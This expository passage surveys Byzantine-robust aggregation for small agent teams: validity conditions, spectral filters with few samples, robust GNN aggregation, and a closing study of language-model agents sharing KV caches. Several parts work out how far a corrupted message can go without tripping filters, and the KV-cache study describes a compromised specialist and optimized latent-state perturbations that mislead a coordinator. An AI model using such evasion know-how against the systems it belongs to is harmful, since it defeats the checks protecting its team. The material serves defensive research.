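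In *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026) argue that high-dimensional results should not have to lie in the hull of the honest messages. The honest vectors may span only a few dimensions while the corrupted ones point elsewhere, so a useful result can easily fall outside the hull. They propose using the smallest ball that contains the honest messages instead. Guaranteeing a result inside that ball can still require a number of senders that grows with d. But an honest majority is enough if the result may lie up to c times the radius from the ball's center, for a suitable constant c.

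The best possible rule achieves a c below √2 in any number of dimensions. For eight messages and one adversary, the paper's formulas give a c of 2.33 for the geometric median and 1.29 for minimum-diameter averaging, which works like SMEA but chooses the group of n − f messages with the smallest distance between its two farthest members. The box guarantee alone gives only √d, which is 8 for messages of 64 numbers.

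The running example easily meets these limits. The ball's radius is about 7.4, and its center is close to the honest average. The trimmed mean stays within about 3.0 of that average, so it is well inside the ball despite the factor of 8, which has to cover every point in the box. The ball guarantee rules out absurd results but is too loose to help a designer choose between reasonable rules.

### When the hull guarantee increases the error

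A rule that always keeps its result in the hull can end up much farther from the honest average than one that doesn't. Cambus and Melnyk prove this with an example that also works for eight messages of six numbers each, the greatest length at which eight messages are guaranteed to have a safe area. Six honest teammates send a vector v, at a distance x from zero, each with a tiny change in a different coordinate. The seventh honest teammate and the adversary both send zeros.

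The honest average is 6/7 of the way from zero to v. But the tiny changes make the six similar messages linearly independent, so leaving out any one of them rules out every point where it has positive weight, and only zero remains in the safe area. If v lies along the first axis, the errors are approximately as follows.

| Rule | Result | Distance from the honest average |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule with the hull guarantee | 0 | 0.86x |
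| Coordinate-wise median | v | 0.14x |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 0.83v | 0.02x |

If a particular one of the six similar messages were corrupted, the median and trimmed mean would violate the hull guarantee, but by no more than the size of the tiny changes. The hull rule avoids this violation but has an error of 0.86x as a result.

Cambus and Melnyk therefore accept the box guarantee and try to get close to the honest average. They compare a rule's error with the smallest error the receiver could guarantee. The receiver computes the average of every subset of n − f messages and finds the smallest ball that contains these averages. Any of them could be the honest average, so the center of the ball is the safest guess, with an error of at most the ball's radius R. A rule's approximation ratio is its error divided by R. In the example above, R is x/14, so the hull rule's ratio is 12.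 No rule with the hull guarantee can have a worst-case ratio below 2d.

*Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) applies this measure to a single server and proves that the trimmed mean's ratio is at most 2√n or 2√d, whichever is smaller, where n is the number of messages and d is the number of coordinates in each. The bound therefore stops growing with d once d exceeds n. For eight messages of 64 numbers, the upper bound is 5.7, and the paper's lower bound for any rule with the box guarantee is 1.9.

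A low ratio doesn't ensure that the result is close to the honest average, because the adversary can increase R. If a corrupted message is 1,000 units away, R is about 71, so the center of the ball is about 71 from the honest average and still has the best possible ratio of 1. The box guarantee prevents this by keeping every coordinate of the result within the range of the honest messages.

The center of the ball also did poorly in experiments with ten clients training a digit-recognition model. Even without an attack, it took 40,000 rounds to exceed 77% accuracy, far more than minimum-diameter averaging or a box rule needed, so Cambus and colleagues didn't test it under attack. They left out the safe-area rule because their models had 200 dimensions, and tolerating even one faulty client would have required 202 clients.

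The box can also help when several receivers have to agree. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) finds that repeatedly taking the geometric median guarantees that the agents' vectors converge if it is combined with the box, but not if it is used alone or with the safe area.

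## What spectral estimators can do with a handful of messages

The guarantees for spectral filtering assume thousands of messages of 64 numbers each, but a team of eight supplies only eight messages. In *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, Anderson and Phillips (2025) compared many robust estimators on data with at least as many coordinates as vectors. The standard filter failed badly on this data, but a small change to its threshold fixed the problem. Even their smallest tests used more vectors than a small team has messages, so the second half of this section extends the results by calculation.

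### Fewer vectors than coordinates

In the main tests, the honest vectors come from a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction. The default is 500 vectors with 500 coordinates each, and 10% of the vectors are corrupted. Anderson and Phillips varied the number of vectors from 20 to about 5,000, the number of coordinates from 20 to about 1,000, and the corrupted fraction up to 45%. They averaged each result over five runs. Error is the distance from the distribution's mean, and the benchmark is the average of the honest vectors alone.

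The simpler estimators were the plain average, the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean, the geometric median, and the median of means. The median of means splits the vectors into ten groups, averages each group, and takes the coordinate-wise median of the ten averages. A simplified version of an algorithm by Lee and Valiant makes a rough estimate from half of the vectors, then averages the other half, leaving out the vectors farthest from that estimate.

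The spectral methods included the eigenvalue filter, quantum entropy scoring and recursive halving. Two others give each vector a weight. One uses gradient descent to find weights that make the largest directional variance small, and the other solves a semidefinite program, which is much slower.

Anderson and Phillips tried several kinds of corruption:

- a tight cluster in a random direction at distance √d from the mean, where the honest vectors also lie
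- two such clusters, 75 degrees apart
- a mixture from the earlier tests by Diakonikolas and colleagues, in which some corrupted vectors have one or two large coordinates and the others are off by at most 1 in each
- vectors with every coordinate between 0 and 2 above the mean
- outliers at 10 and 20 times the usual distance
- deletion, in which the adversary adds nothing but removes the honest vectors that are most extreme in some direction

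### Why the usual threshold removes honest vectors

This table gives the errors for vectors of 500 numbers with a simple form of corruption. "Corrected" refers to the new threshold.

| Method | Error, 200 vectors | Error, 500 vectors | Seconds, 500 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.74 | 2.47 | less than 0.001 |
| Eigenvalue filter, original | 17.06 | 13.49 | 0.5 |
| Eigenvalue filter, corrected | 1.69 | 1.07 | 0.2 |
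| Entropy scoring, original | 20.88 | 20.81 | 2.7 |
| Entropy scoring, corrected | 1.70 | 1.04 | 0.7 |
| Recursive halving | 1.76 | 1.14 | 0.8 |
| Weights by gradient descent | 1.68 | 1.08 | 82 |
| Semidefinite program, original | 5.62 | 1.62 | 1,077 |
| Semidefinite program, corrected | 1.67 | 1.17 | 1,183 |

With 200 vectors, 180 are honest, and their average has an expected error of √(500/180) = 1.67. The corrected methods therefore have almost no room to improve, while the original filter's error is six times what it would be with no filtering.

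The original filter stops once the largest directional variance falls to 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), which coincidentally is also 1.69 for ε = 0.1. This threshold would be reasonable if the sample variance of the honest vectors were close to 1 in every direction. In a small sample it isn't, even though the variance of the underlying distribution is.

To see why, write the n honest vectors, measured from the distribution's mean, as the rows of a matrix A with d columns. The variance along a direction v of length 1 is ‖Av‖²/n. If we choose v before seeing the data, Av has n entries of variance 1, so its length is about √n and the variance is about 1. The filter chooses v afterwards, to make the variance as large as possible. With only one coordinate there is nothing to choose, and the length is still about √n. With only one vector, v can point straight at it, and the length is about √d. A theorem by the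 mathematician Roman Vershynin covers the cases in between. The greatest length is below √n + √d + t with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−t²/2), for any t ≥ 0. Squaring this and dividing by n gives the corrected limit on the largest directional variance:

(1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)²

With 1,000 vectors per coordinate, as in the tests by Diakonikolas and colleagues, √(d/n) is 0.03 and makes little difference. With 200 vectors of 500 numbers it is 1.58, so the largest variance is about (1 + 1.58)² = 6.7 even without tampering. This exceeds the original filter's threshold for corruption, so the filter removes vectors. Removing them raises the largest variance further, to about 10 with 100 honest vectors and 36 with 20. A single honest vector has an error of about 22.4 and the average of two about 15.8, so the errors in the table suggest that the original filters often ended with only one or two vectors.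 For ε = 0.1, the original threshold is high enough to avoid this only with at least about 11 vectors per coordinate, or 5,500 vectors of 500 numbers.

The filter measures variance around the sample's own average, since it doesn't know the true mean. Anderson and Phillips allow for this in their Theorem 1 with an extra term. With probability at least 1 − 3exp(−t²/2), they show, the largest variance is at most

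(1 + √(d/n) + t/√n + √(d + t√(2d) + t²)/n)²

They then show that the last term is minor when n is at least 16 and run the corrected filters without it, using t = 10. The term is unnecessary for any n, because a sample's variance around its own average is never larger than its variance around another point.

For 200 vectors of 500 numbers, the corrected threshold is 10.8. A cluster of 20 corrupted vectors at distance √500 adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 500 = 45 to the variance in its direction, so the filter still finds it easily.

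RandEigen, the filter by Lee and colleagues, needs no such threshold. It can still remove honest vectors, but it runs for a limited number of rounds, so it can't keep removing them indefinitely.

### How the simpler rules fared

The coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median did much worse than the corrected spectral methods against the tight cluster, even with thousands of vectors. When the corrupted fraction was large, they seemed to do worse than the plain average. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a corrupted message of ordinary length shifts the median and the trimmed mean slightly more than it shifts the average. Randomly rotating the data before estimation slightly changed the results of the coordinate-wise rules but not the overall pattern.

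The median of means did almost as well as the spectral methods at 10% corruption, but much worse at higher levels. Its success at 10% is surprising because, if the groups were random, each would contain about 10% corrupted vectors, and all ten averages would shift the same way. The result may therefore depend on how the vectors were divided. The method offers a small team nothing new, because with fewer than ten vectors, Anderson and Phillips put each in its own group, which makes the result the coordinate-wise median.

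Without corruption, no method noticeably beat the plain average, and the coordinate-wise median was slightly worse. When the adversary could only delete vectors, which resembles jamming some teammates' messages, no method beat the average. The geometric median and the best spectral methods nearly matched it, and the coordinate-wise median was clearly worse.

In tests where the honest vectors weren't normally distributed, Laplace and Poisson distributions made little difference. With a heavy-tailed t-distribution, several spectral methods beat even the average of the honest vectors, because that average is a poor estimate when extreme values are common. A mixture of three honest clusters is probably the most relevant case for learned messages, since the CommNet messages that Sukhbaatar and colleagues plotted also fell into clusters. On this mixture, the corrected filter, recursive halving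 and the gradient-descent weights got much worse as corruption increased. Anderson and Phillips suspect that these methods sometimes removed an entire honest cluster.

### Language, image and word embeddings

Anderson and Phillips also tested embeddings, the vectors a trained network uses to represent its input. Embeddings are more like learned messages than random numbers are, because training determined their coordinates too.

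For the language test, ChatGPT wrote 400 sentences using "field" to mean farmland and 400 using it to mean an area of study. Four language models turned each occurrence of the word into a vector of 384 to 768 numbers. The test used 400 vectors in total, with farmland vectors as the honest data and study vectors as the corruption.

The image test mixed pictures of dogs into pictures of cats and used 1,000 vectors of 512 to 2,048 numbers each. The word test mixed unpleasant words into pleasant ones and used only 100 vectors of 50 to 300 numbers each. Its vectors came from GloVe, an older system that gives each word a single fixed vector.

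| Method | Language | Images | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy scoring, corrected | Nearly matched the honest average | Nearly matched the honest average | Best at 200 and 300 numbers, but well short of the honest average |
| Eigenvalue filter, corrected | Failed badly | Failed badly | Same as the plain average |
| Median of means | Clearly better than the plain average | Better than the plain average | Little or no better than the plain average |
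| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | Slightly better than the plain average | Much worse than the plain average | Similar to the plain average or slightly worse |

The corrected filter still failed on language and images because its threshold assumes variance 1 in every direction. Anderson and Phillips rescaled the data so that the average variance per coordinate was 1, but embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. Entropy scoring used the same rescaling and threshold, and succeeded only with an additional rule that stopped it once it had removed more than twice the expected fraction of corrupted vectors. The same rule barely helped the filter, so how entropy scoring ranks the vectors must also matter.

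The filter failed even with 5,000 image vectors of 512 numbers each. On that data, only entropy scoring and the median of means consistently beat the plain average. A shortage of vectors is therefore only part of the difficulty with learned representations.

Anderson and Phillips ran some embedding tests with as few as ten vectors, but only without corruption. They left out one vector at a time and measured its distance from the estimate based on the rest. No method did significantly better than the plain average.

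### From twenty vectors to eight

The smallest corrupted samples in the plots have 20 vectors, two and a half times as many as the running example. Their ratio of dimension to sample size is more extreme, since 500 coordinates and 20 vectors give a ratio of 25, compared with eight in the running example. But at 10% corruption, two of the 20 vectors are corrupted, and a spectral method can use their shared direction.

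With n = 20, d = 500 and t = 10, the corrected filter probably still removes nothing. Its threshold is (1 + 5 + 2.24)² = 67.8, but two corrupted vectors in a tight cluster at the usual distance raise the largest variance to only about 50, so the filter returns the plain average. It starts to react to this attack when there are around 30 vectors in total.

Measuring error from the distribution's mean hides this almost completely. The average of the 18 honest vectors has an expected error of √(500/18) = 5.27, and so does the plain average of all 20, since the corrupted vectors lie no farther from the mean than the honest ones. Measured from the honest average, however, the plain average is off by about 2.35.

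### Sampling error and the adversary's share

The comparison at n = 20 follows a general rule. The sampling error of n messages is about √(d/n) when the variance is 1 in every direction. If f corrupted messages all lie in the same direction at the usual distance √d, they shift the average by (f/n)√d. The ratio of this shift to the sampling error is f/√n, which doesn't depend on the dimension, so up to constants the adversary adds less error than sampling does whenever f is below √n.

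For eight messages, √n is 2.83, so the sampling error is larger than the error from corruption when there are one or two adversaries. If one message in eight is corrupted, the sampling error is larger for any team of fewer than 64.

Bateni and colleagues give error rates that show what a better rule could achieve. The squared error is of order r/n + ε²d for the coordinate-wise and geometric medians, where r is the effective rank, and of order r/n + ε² for the Tukey median, where the dimension factor d is absent. The last row of this table has the same proportions as one of their tests, with ten vectors per coordinate and 20% corruption.

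| | Sampling, r/n | Adversary's share with a median, ε²d | Adversary's share without the dimension factor, ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 messages of 64 numbers, 1 corrupted | 8.0 | 1.0 | 0.016 |
| 200 vectors of 500 numbers, 20 corrupted | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.010 |
| 640 vectors of 64 numbers, 128 corrupted | 0.1 | 2.56 | 0.040 |

Ignoring constants, removing the dimension factor would reduce the total error for eight messages from √9.0 = 3.0 to √8.016 = 2.8, and in the last row from 1.6 to 0.4. Bateni and colleagues observed this kind of gap when they increased the dimension. The errors of the two medians grew, while the error of their spectral method stayed flat.

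So if teammates are making noisy estimates of the same quantity, a spectral rule can't improve much on a median in a team of eight. This argument doesn't apply to a receiver that wants the average of the honest messages actually sent, since that target involves no sampling error.

### At most six directions

The honest average has a different advantage for a small team. Subtract it from each of the n − f honest messages. The resulting vectors add up to zero, so the last one is determined by the others, and together they span at most n − f − 1 directions. No direction's variance exceeds the largest, so

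total variance ≤ min(d, n − f − 1) × (largest directional variance)

For a small team, this gives a much lower factor than the d that Allouah and colleagues use. The penalty is the square root of this factor, so in the running example it is at most √6 ≈ 2.4 instead of √64 = 8.

| Messages n | Adversaries f | Directions, at most | Penalty, 64 numbers | Penalty, 1,024 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
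| 8 | 1 | 6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 3 | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 2 | 17 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 66 | 1 | 64 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 200 | 20 | 179 | 8.0 | 13.4 |

With one adversary, the penalty for messages of 64 numbers can reach its full value of 8 only if there are at least 66 messages. Even the penalty of 2.4 is a worst case, which occurs when the seven honest messages vary equally in all six directions. In the running example, the ratio of the two variances is typically about 3.9, so the penalty is about 2.

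This also limits how much any other rule could improve on the trimmed mean. For eight messages with one adversary, the trimmed mean's squared error is at most one sixth of the honest messages' total variance, and no rule can guarantee a squared error below one sixth of their largest directional variance. The trimmed mean's bound on the unsquared error is therefore within a factor of √6 of the best possible, for messages of any length.

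The absolute error can still grow with the message length. But a spectral rule's guarantee also gets worse, because adding coordinates raises the largest directional variance of the seven honest messages.

### How far one message can go before a filter reacts

With the corrected threshold, we can also calculate what a filter would miss in the running example. If the corrupted message lies at distance R from the average of the seven honest ones, it shifts the plain average by R/8 and adds 7R²/64 to the variance in the direction of that shift, where the honest messages contribute roughly 1.

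With n = 8, d = 64 and t = 3, the four terms in Theorem 1 are 1, 2.83, 1.06 and 1.29. They add up to 6.18, so the variance limit is 6.18², or 38.2. The chance that eight honest messages exceed this limit is at most 3exp(−4.5), or 3.3%. The corrupted message reaches the limit at a distance of about 18.5 from the average of the other seven, where it shifts the overall average by 2.3. An honest message typically lies only about 8.6 from the average of the other seven, so the adversary can go more than twice as far before the filter removes anything.

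A simpler check measures each message's distance from the average of the other seven, regardless of direction. This works well because honest messages of 64 numbers have very similar lengths. When all eight messages are honest, all eight distances stay below about 10.6 in roughly 97% of cases. A corrupted message within that distance shifts the average by at most 1.3.

The comparison slightly understates the filter's performance, because the threshold in Theorem 1 is higher than necessary for so few messages. Dropping the theorem's unnecessary last term lowers the threshold to 23.9. A standard approximation for the largest eigenvalue suggests that a threshold of about 15 would keep false alarms near 3%.

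| Check | Threshold | Greatest distance that passes | Shift of the plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest variance, Theorem 1 with t = 3 | 38.2 | 18.5 | 2.3 |
| Largest variance, last term removed | 23.9 | 14.4 | 1.8 |
| Largest variance, threshold fitted to honest messages | about 15 | about 11 | about 1.4 |
| Distance from the average of the others | 10.6 | 10.6 | 1.3 |

Even with the best threshold, the spectral check performs no better than the simple distance check. Eight random vectors of 64 numbers are nearly at right angles to one another, so the variance along any one vector's direction comes almost entirely from that vector. The largest variance therefore depends mainly on the length of the longest message, which the distance check measures directly.

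Spectral methods have an advantage when several corrupted vectors point in a similar direction. In the test with 200 vectors, each vector alone adds about 2.5 to the variance along its own direction, but a cluster of 20 corrupted vectors adds 45 along theirs. With eight messages, two corrupted ones at an ordinary distance and in the same direction would bring the largest variance to about 15, which is borderline. Three would bring it to about 19, which is above the fitted threshold. A single corrupted message has no others adding variance along its direction, so if its length is ordinary, it passes both checks and shifts the average by about 1.1.

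In the distance check, the receiver should remove the farthest message and then measure again, because a message a million units away distorts the averages used to judge the honest ones. The check is weaker when honest messages vary in only a few directions, because their lengths then differ more. If the total variance of 64 were spread over three directions, the receiver would have to accept distances up to about 18 to keep the same rate of false alarms, and a corrupted message could then shift the average by 2.2.

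### When the receiver doesn't know the covariance

All of these thresholds assume that the receiver knows how honest messages vary. Anderson and Phillips instead estimated the total variance from the corrupted sample, rescaled the vectors to an average variance of 1 per coordinate, ran the filter and scaled the result back. With hundreds of vectors, this worked nearly as well as knowing the variance when the variance was the same in every direction. It also worked fairly well when the variance declined steadily across coordinates from 25 to 0.1, though the eigenvalue filter lost some accuracy.

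With eight messages, the corrupted one adds R²/8 to the estimated total variance, or R²/512 per coordinate, so the rescaling hides most of its effect. The largest variance after rescaling approaches 56 as R grows and never gets much higher. With the Theorem 1 threshold of 38.2, the adversary could place the corrupted message about 30 away and shift the average by 3.8 without triggering the filter. With the published setting of t = 10, the corrected threshold would be 54.2, barely below the maximum, and the message could lie about 115 away and shift the average by 14.

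A more robust estimate of the total variance isn't necessarily safer. The estimate Lai, Rao and Vempala proposed was often too low in these tests, and the filters then failed catastrophically. When the estimate is too low, honest vectors look too spread out, so the filter keeps removing them. Anderson and Phillips consider this potentially worse than an estimate that is too high, which a receiver can often correct by discarding obvious outliers first.

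A full covariance matrix is even harder to estimate. Eight messages vary in at most seven directions around their average, so their sample covariance gives a variance of zero in the other 57. Suppose the receiver ignores those 57 and uses the sample covariance to measure each message's distance from the average in standard deviations. If the eight messages are linearly independent, every one of them is exactly √7 ≈ 2.65 standard deviations away. This holds even if one message is a million units from the rest, because it increases the sample variance in its own direction by enough to keep its distance at √7.

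Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that robustly estimating a covariance matrix takes roughly d²/ε² vectors, ignoring logarithmic factors. For vectors of 64 numbers, with one in eight bad, this is about 262,000. Their tests of covariance estimation used fewer, about 200 vectors per coordinate, but that would still be 12,800 vectors here.

### Covariance from stored messages

Chen and Cherapanamjeri point out that estimators with good guarantees relative to the honest covariance often assume that this covariance can be estimated from the data to within a constant factor. The eight messages in a single step are too few for that, but honest messages stored from a simulator might be enough.

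The √(d/n) formula also shows how many messages are enough. With N independent honest messages, the estimated covariance has a relative error γ of about (1 + √(d/N))² − 1. Bateni and colleagues prove that if γ is at most 1/2, using an approximate covariance adds a term of order √(εγ) to their method's error. The table lists the results of these formulas for messages of 64 numbers, with ε = 1/8 and variance 1 in every direction.

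| Stored messages N | Relative error γ | Added error √(εγ) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.96 | Outside the theorem |
| 1,300 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 6,400 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 64,000 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

All of these added errors are small compared with a sampling error of about 3, so a few thousand stored messages should be enough, and more would help little. However, the theorem shows only how the errors scale. In the version for a known covariance, the explicit constant is about 600 for this example, which makes the bound too loose to be useful for eight messages.

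The receiver also has to estimate how honest messages vary within a single step. If it pools messages from many steps, the estimated covariance also includes how the team's average changes from step to step. If each kind of variation has a variance of 1 in every direction, the pooled variance is 2, the limit for the distance check rises from 10.6 to 15.0, and a corrupted message can shift the average by 1.9 instead of 1.3. Subtracting each step's average before pooling avoids this. Each step's eight messages then provide seven independent deviations, so collecting 1,300 deviations takes about 190 steps, or more in practice because consecutive steps resemble each other.

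The recordings should come from the fully trained team, because the senders' networks change throughout training and messages from an early stage may use a different encoding.

A spread that depends on the situation is harder to handle. Messages may be nearly identical while nothing happens and differ widely when one agent spots an enemy. A single covariance matrix averages over both cases, so the receiver allows too much deviation in quiet steps and too little in eventful ones, when the message it discards may be the most important one.

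If the team records messages after deployment, some may be corrupted, and a few large outliers can ruin an ordinary covariance estimate. *Fast and Robust* (2025) compares remedies on samples of 100 to 1,600 vectors, each with 50 numbers. Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, which pulls the estimate toward equal variance in every direction, had a high error at every sample size. Limiting the largest eigenvalues didn't solve the problem either, because the outliers had already changed the eigenvectors. The error of this method eventually rose as the sample grew. Filtering individual vectors before computing the covariance worked better.

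The distance check needs much less recorded data. The receiver can compute how far each stored message lay from the average of the others in its step and choose a limit that very few exceeded. The limit is a single number, so estimating it requires no covariance matrix, and the amount of data needed doesn't grow with the length of the messages. Estimating a limit that only 0.4% of honest messages exceed takes at least about 1,000 stored distances, because even then only four would lie beyond it.

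## What tests on learned embeddings show

The figures for eight messages of 64 numbers mostly come from calculations that assume normally distributed messages, and learned vectors may behave differently. Graph neural networks closely resemble a small team because they combine a few learned vectors at a time. A more recent study covers language-model agents that send each other their internal state.

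### The median in graph neural networks

A graph neural network makes predictions about linked points, called nodes. In a citation network, for example, each node is a paper, each link is a citation, and the model predicts each paper's topic. Every layer combines a node's vector with those of its neighbors, usually in a weighted average.

An attacker can add false links, which bring unsuitable vectors into the average. This attacker has less freedom than a compromised teammate because it can only bring in vectors that belong to existing nodes, but it can often bring in several.

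Chen and colleagues first tested networks that average messages. They tried adding and deleting every possible single link at each node in two citation graphs, Cora and Citeseer. Adding one link could change the prediction for 80% of the nodes in Cora and 85% in Citeseer, while deleting one could do so for only about 14%.

They then replaced the average with the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean and changed nothing else. All the networks had two layers and 64 hidden units, so the learned vectors had 64 numbers. The attack, Nettack, changed one to five links for each of 1,000 target nodes. The accuracies under attack in this table are averages over the five attack sizes, with more weight on the larger attacks.

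| Graph | Vectors per node, on average | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, median | Attacked accuracy, average | Attacked accuracy, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 5.1 | 86.6% | 87.0% | 14% | 31% |
| Cora-ML | 6.7 | 86.0% | 86.1% | 20% | 38% |
| Citeseer | 4.5 | 71.2% | 72.4% | 13% | 24% |
| Pubmed | 5.5 | 85.7% | 86.0% | 8% | 25% |

The median roughly doubled or tripled accuracy under attack, but accuracy was still low, partly because the attacks were so large. If a node has five honest vectors and the attacker adds five more, half of the inputs are bad and the median has reached its breakdown point. These largest attacks make up a third of the score.

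Chen and colleagues trimmed 45% of the values from each end, so the trimmed mean predictably did about as well as the median. With ten vectors or fewer, trimming that much leaves only the middle one or two values, which makes the two rules identical. The test therefore provides little evidence about a trimmed mean that drops only the highest and lowest of eight values.

The median didn't reduce clean accuracy, which is encouraging because the vectors are close in size and number to those in the running example. However, Chen and colleagues found that most nodes are surrounded largely by nodes of the same class. A paper's neighbors therefore give the network similar information, and it loses little by ignoring unusual values. Ignoring them could lose more when teammates each see something different, because an unusual value may carry information that only one teammate has.

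### Weighting whole vectors

Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, also wanted a robust replacement for the average. They tried a smooth coordinate-wise median, built on an approximate sort that passes gradients to all its inputs, but it took too much computation to run at every aggregation step. They instead based their own rule on the medoid, the input vector with the smallest total distance to the others.

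Their Soft Medoid is a weighted average of all the vectors. The weight of a vector xᵢ is proportional to

exp(−(total distance from xᵢ to all the vectors) / T)

T is a "temperature" that the designer chooses. When T is close to zero, the most central vector gets all the weight, so the result is the ordinary medoid. When T is very large, all the weights are equal, giving the plain average. The Soft Medoid is rotation-equivariant because it depends only on distances.

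The main tests used graph diffusion, which links each node to others further away, so that a node could combine up to 64 vectors, each with 64 numbers in the first layer. Geisler and colleagues measured robustness with certificates, which guarantee that no change of a given size can alter a prediction. To get them, they had the network classify many randomly altered copies of the graph and took a majority vote. The table gives the results for Cora ML.

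| Rule, with graph diffusion | Added links that the certificate covers, on average | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.25 | 83.5% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.41 | 80.1% |
| Medoid | 0.73 | 72.4% |
| Soft Medoid, T = 1 | 0.66 | 82.3% |
| Soft Medoid, T = 0.5 | 0.79 | 79.5% |
| Soft Medoid, T = 0.2 | 0.89 | 77.0% |

With T = 1, the Soft Medoid beats the coordinate-wise median on both measures. The medoid's low clean accuracy fits the earlier objection to Krum that a single message approximates the average poorly. Even the best rule's certificate covers less than one added link on average.

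The Soft Medoid worked better for nodes with many neighbors. Geisler and colleagues suggest that when a node has few neighbors, it is hard to separate honest vectors from outliers, and a few added links are enough to exceed the breakdown point. Graph diffusion helps by supplying more vectors, but this isn't an option for a team of eight.

### The Soft Median and the length of the vectors

A vector's total distance to the others takes a lot of memory to compute for nodes with many neighbors. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, therefore replaced it with the distance to the coordinate-wise median. In their Soft Median, the weight of each vector is proportional to

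exp(−(distance to the coordinate-wise median) / (T√d))

The √d allows for the greater distances between longer vectors.

In the running example, a typical honest message lies about 7.7 from the median, so with T = 1 its weight is proportional to exp(−7.7/8) = 0.38. A corrupted message with 100 in every coordinate lies about 800 away and gets practically no weight. The adversary does best with a message only slightly longer than an honest one. This shifts the result by about 1.1, compared with 1.41 for the coordinate-wise median and 1.07 for the geometric median. The error still grows with the dimension. With 1,024 coordinates, all the distances are four times as long and dividing by √d keeps the weights the same, so the shift is also four times as large.

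In one test, an attacker changed 10% of the links in Cora ML. With graph diffusion and a weighted average, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 67.4%. With the Soft Median it fell from 82.4% to 75.2%, and with the Soft Medoid from 81.9% to 76.1%. Geisler and colleagues also measured how far an attack moved the embeddings, which is closer to the error the theory describes. By this measure, the Soft Median's error was only 20% lower than an ordinary weighted sum's.

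### Attacks designed for the defense

Most of these results come from attacks that did not account for the defense. Nettack selects links using a simplified linear model of the network, and the attacks on Cora ML were designed against a network that averages messages. An adaptive attack instead uses full knowledge of the defended network.

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, surveyed 49 defenses and designed adaptive attacks for seven, including the Soft Median. They chose the seven before running any experiments. Each of the seven was less robust than its original paper had reported, and some did worse than a network with no defense. To attack the Soft Median, they temporarily removed a preprocessing step that discards some links, because it blocked the gradients they needed to find harmful changes. They then tested those changes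 on the complete defense.

The Soft Median still did better than most defenses in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2023), which compared many of them under adaptive attacks on single nodes. Only the Soft Median and two related methods were clearly more robust than an undefended network. As the attacker changed more links, however, all three became less accurate than a simple network that ignores links, which corresponds to an agent in a team doing better by ignoring its messages.

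Hou and colleagues attribute this to a bias that grows with each added link. As described earlier, one bad vector has only a limited pull on the geometric median, but the pulls of several in the same direction add up. This explanation fits the Soft Median less exactly, because the Soft Median gives distant vectors almost no weight. But it measures distance from the coordinate-wise median, which also moves further with every bad vector.

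Hou and colleagues' own rule makes a message's pull weaken with distance and disappear beyond a threshold γ. They illustrate it with honest points scattered around (0, 0) with variance 1 and outliers around (8, 8). The outliers are about 11.3 from the center and most honest points are within 2 or 3, so a suitable γ is easy to find. Finding one is much harder for high-dimensional vectors that vary in every direction. In the running example, honest messages lie about 7.4 from their average. A useful γ has to be larger than that, so a corrupted message of ordinary length keeps its pull. The method should work better on learned vectors that vary in only a few directions, and Hou and colleagues report that it makes graph networks considerably more robust.

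Chen and colleagues used 64 hidden units throughout, and so did Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, to make the comparison between methods fair. The tests show how robust rules perform on vectors of about the right length, but they don't settle the argument about √d, because they don't show how the error changes with that length.

### Language-model agents that share their internal state

Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, studied much larger learned messages in the form of KV caches. A KV cache holds vectors, called keys and values, for each word or part of a word that a language model has read. The model uses these vectors to process whatever comes next. In their system, several "specialist" agents each read part of the evidence for a question, then send their caches and a short written statement each to a coordinator, which answers the question.

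The main tests used 65 questions and the small language model Qwen3-4B. Each question had about four specialists, one of them compromised. Together, the specialists sent 279 MB of cache per question, or roughly 35 million numbers each at two bytes per number.

Sharing caches worked better than sharing text. The coordinator gave exactly the right answer to 22 of the 65 questions with caches and 15 with text. That difference could be due to chance, but on 7,405 questions from another test set, HotPotQA, the scores were 45% with caches and 24% with text.

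In one attack, the compromised specialist argued for a chosen wrong answer. The other attacks changed only a small part of the specialist's cache, the entries for five "latent thoughts" that the model computes without writing any text. The table shows the results without any defense. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. In the comparison run, which had no attack, the coordinator got 21 answers right.

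| Attack | Correct answers out of 65 | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 0.471 |
| Specialist argues for a chosen wrong answer | 15 | 0.386 |
| Random replacement of the latent thoughts | 0 | 0.006 |
| Latent thoughts multiplied by 8 | 0 | 0.000 |
| Signs reversed | 23 | 0.476 |
| Random direction, normal magnitude | 23 | 0.492 |
| Optimized direction, normal magnitude | 5 | 0.119 |

Checking the written statements helped only a little, because they can look plausible even when the cache is corrupt. With this check, the coordinator got 10 answers right under random replacement and 9 under multiplication by 8. Systems that exchange only text have no hidden message that such a check could miss. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), for example, each agent scores the actual responses it receives.

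A check on magnitude did much better at first. It removed the most extreme specialist if its key vectors were more than 1.25 times the group's median size. It caught all 65 caches in both the random-replacement and the multiplication attack, without rejecting an honest one. The number of correct answers returned to 22 and 25.

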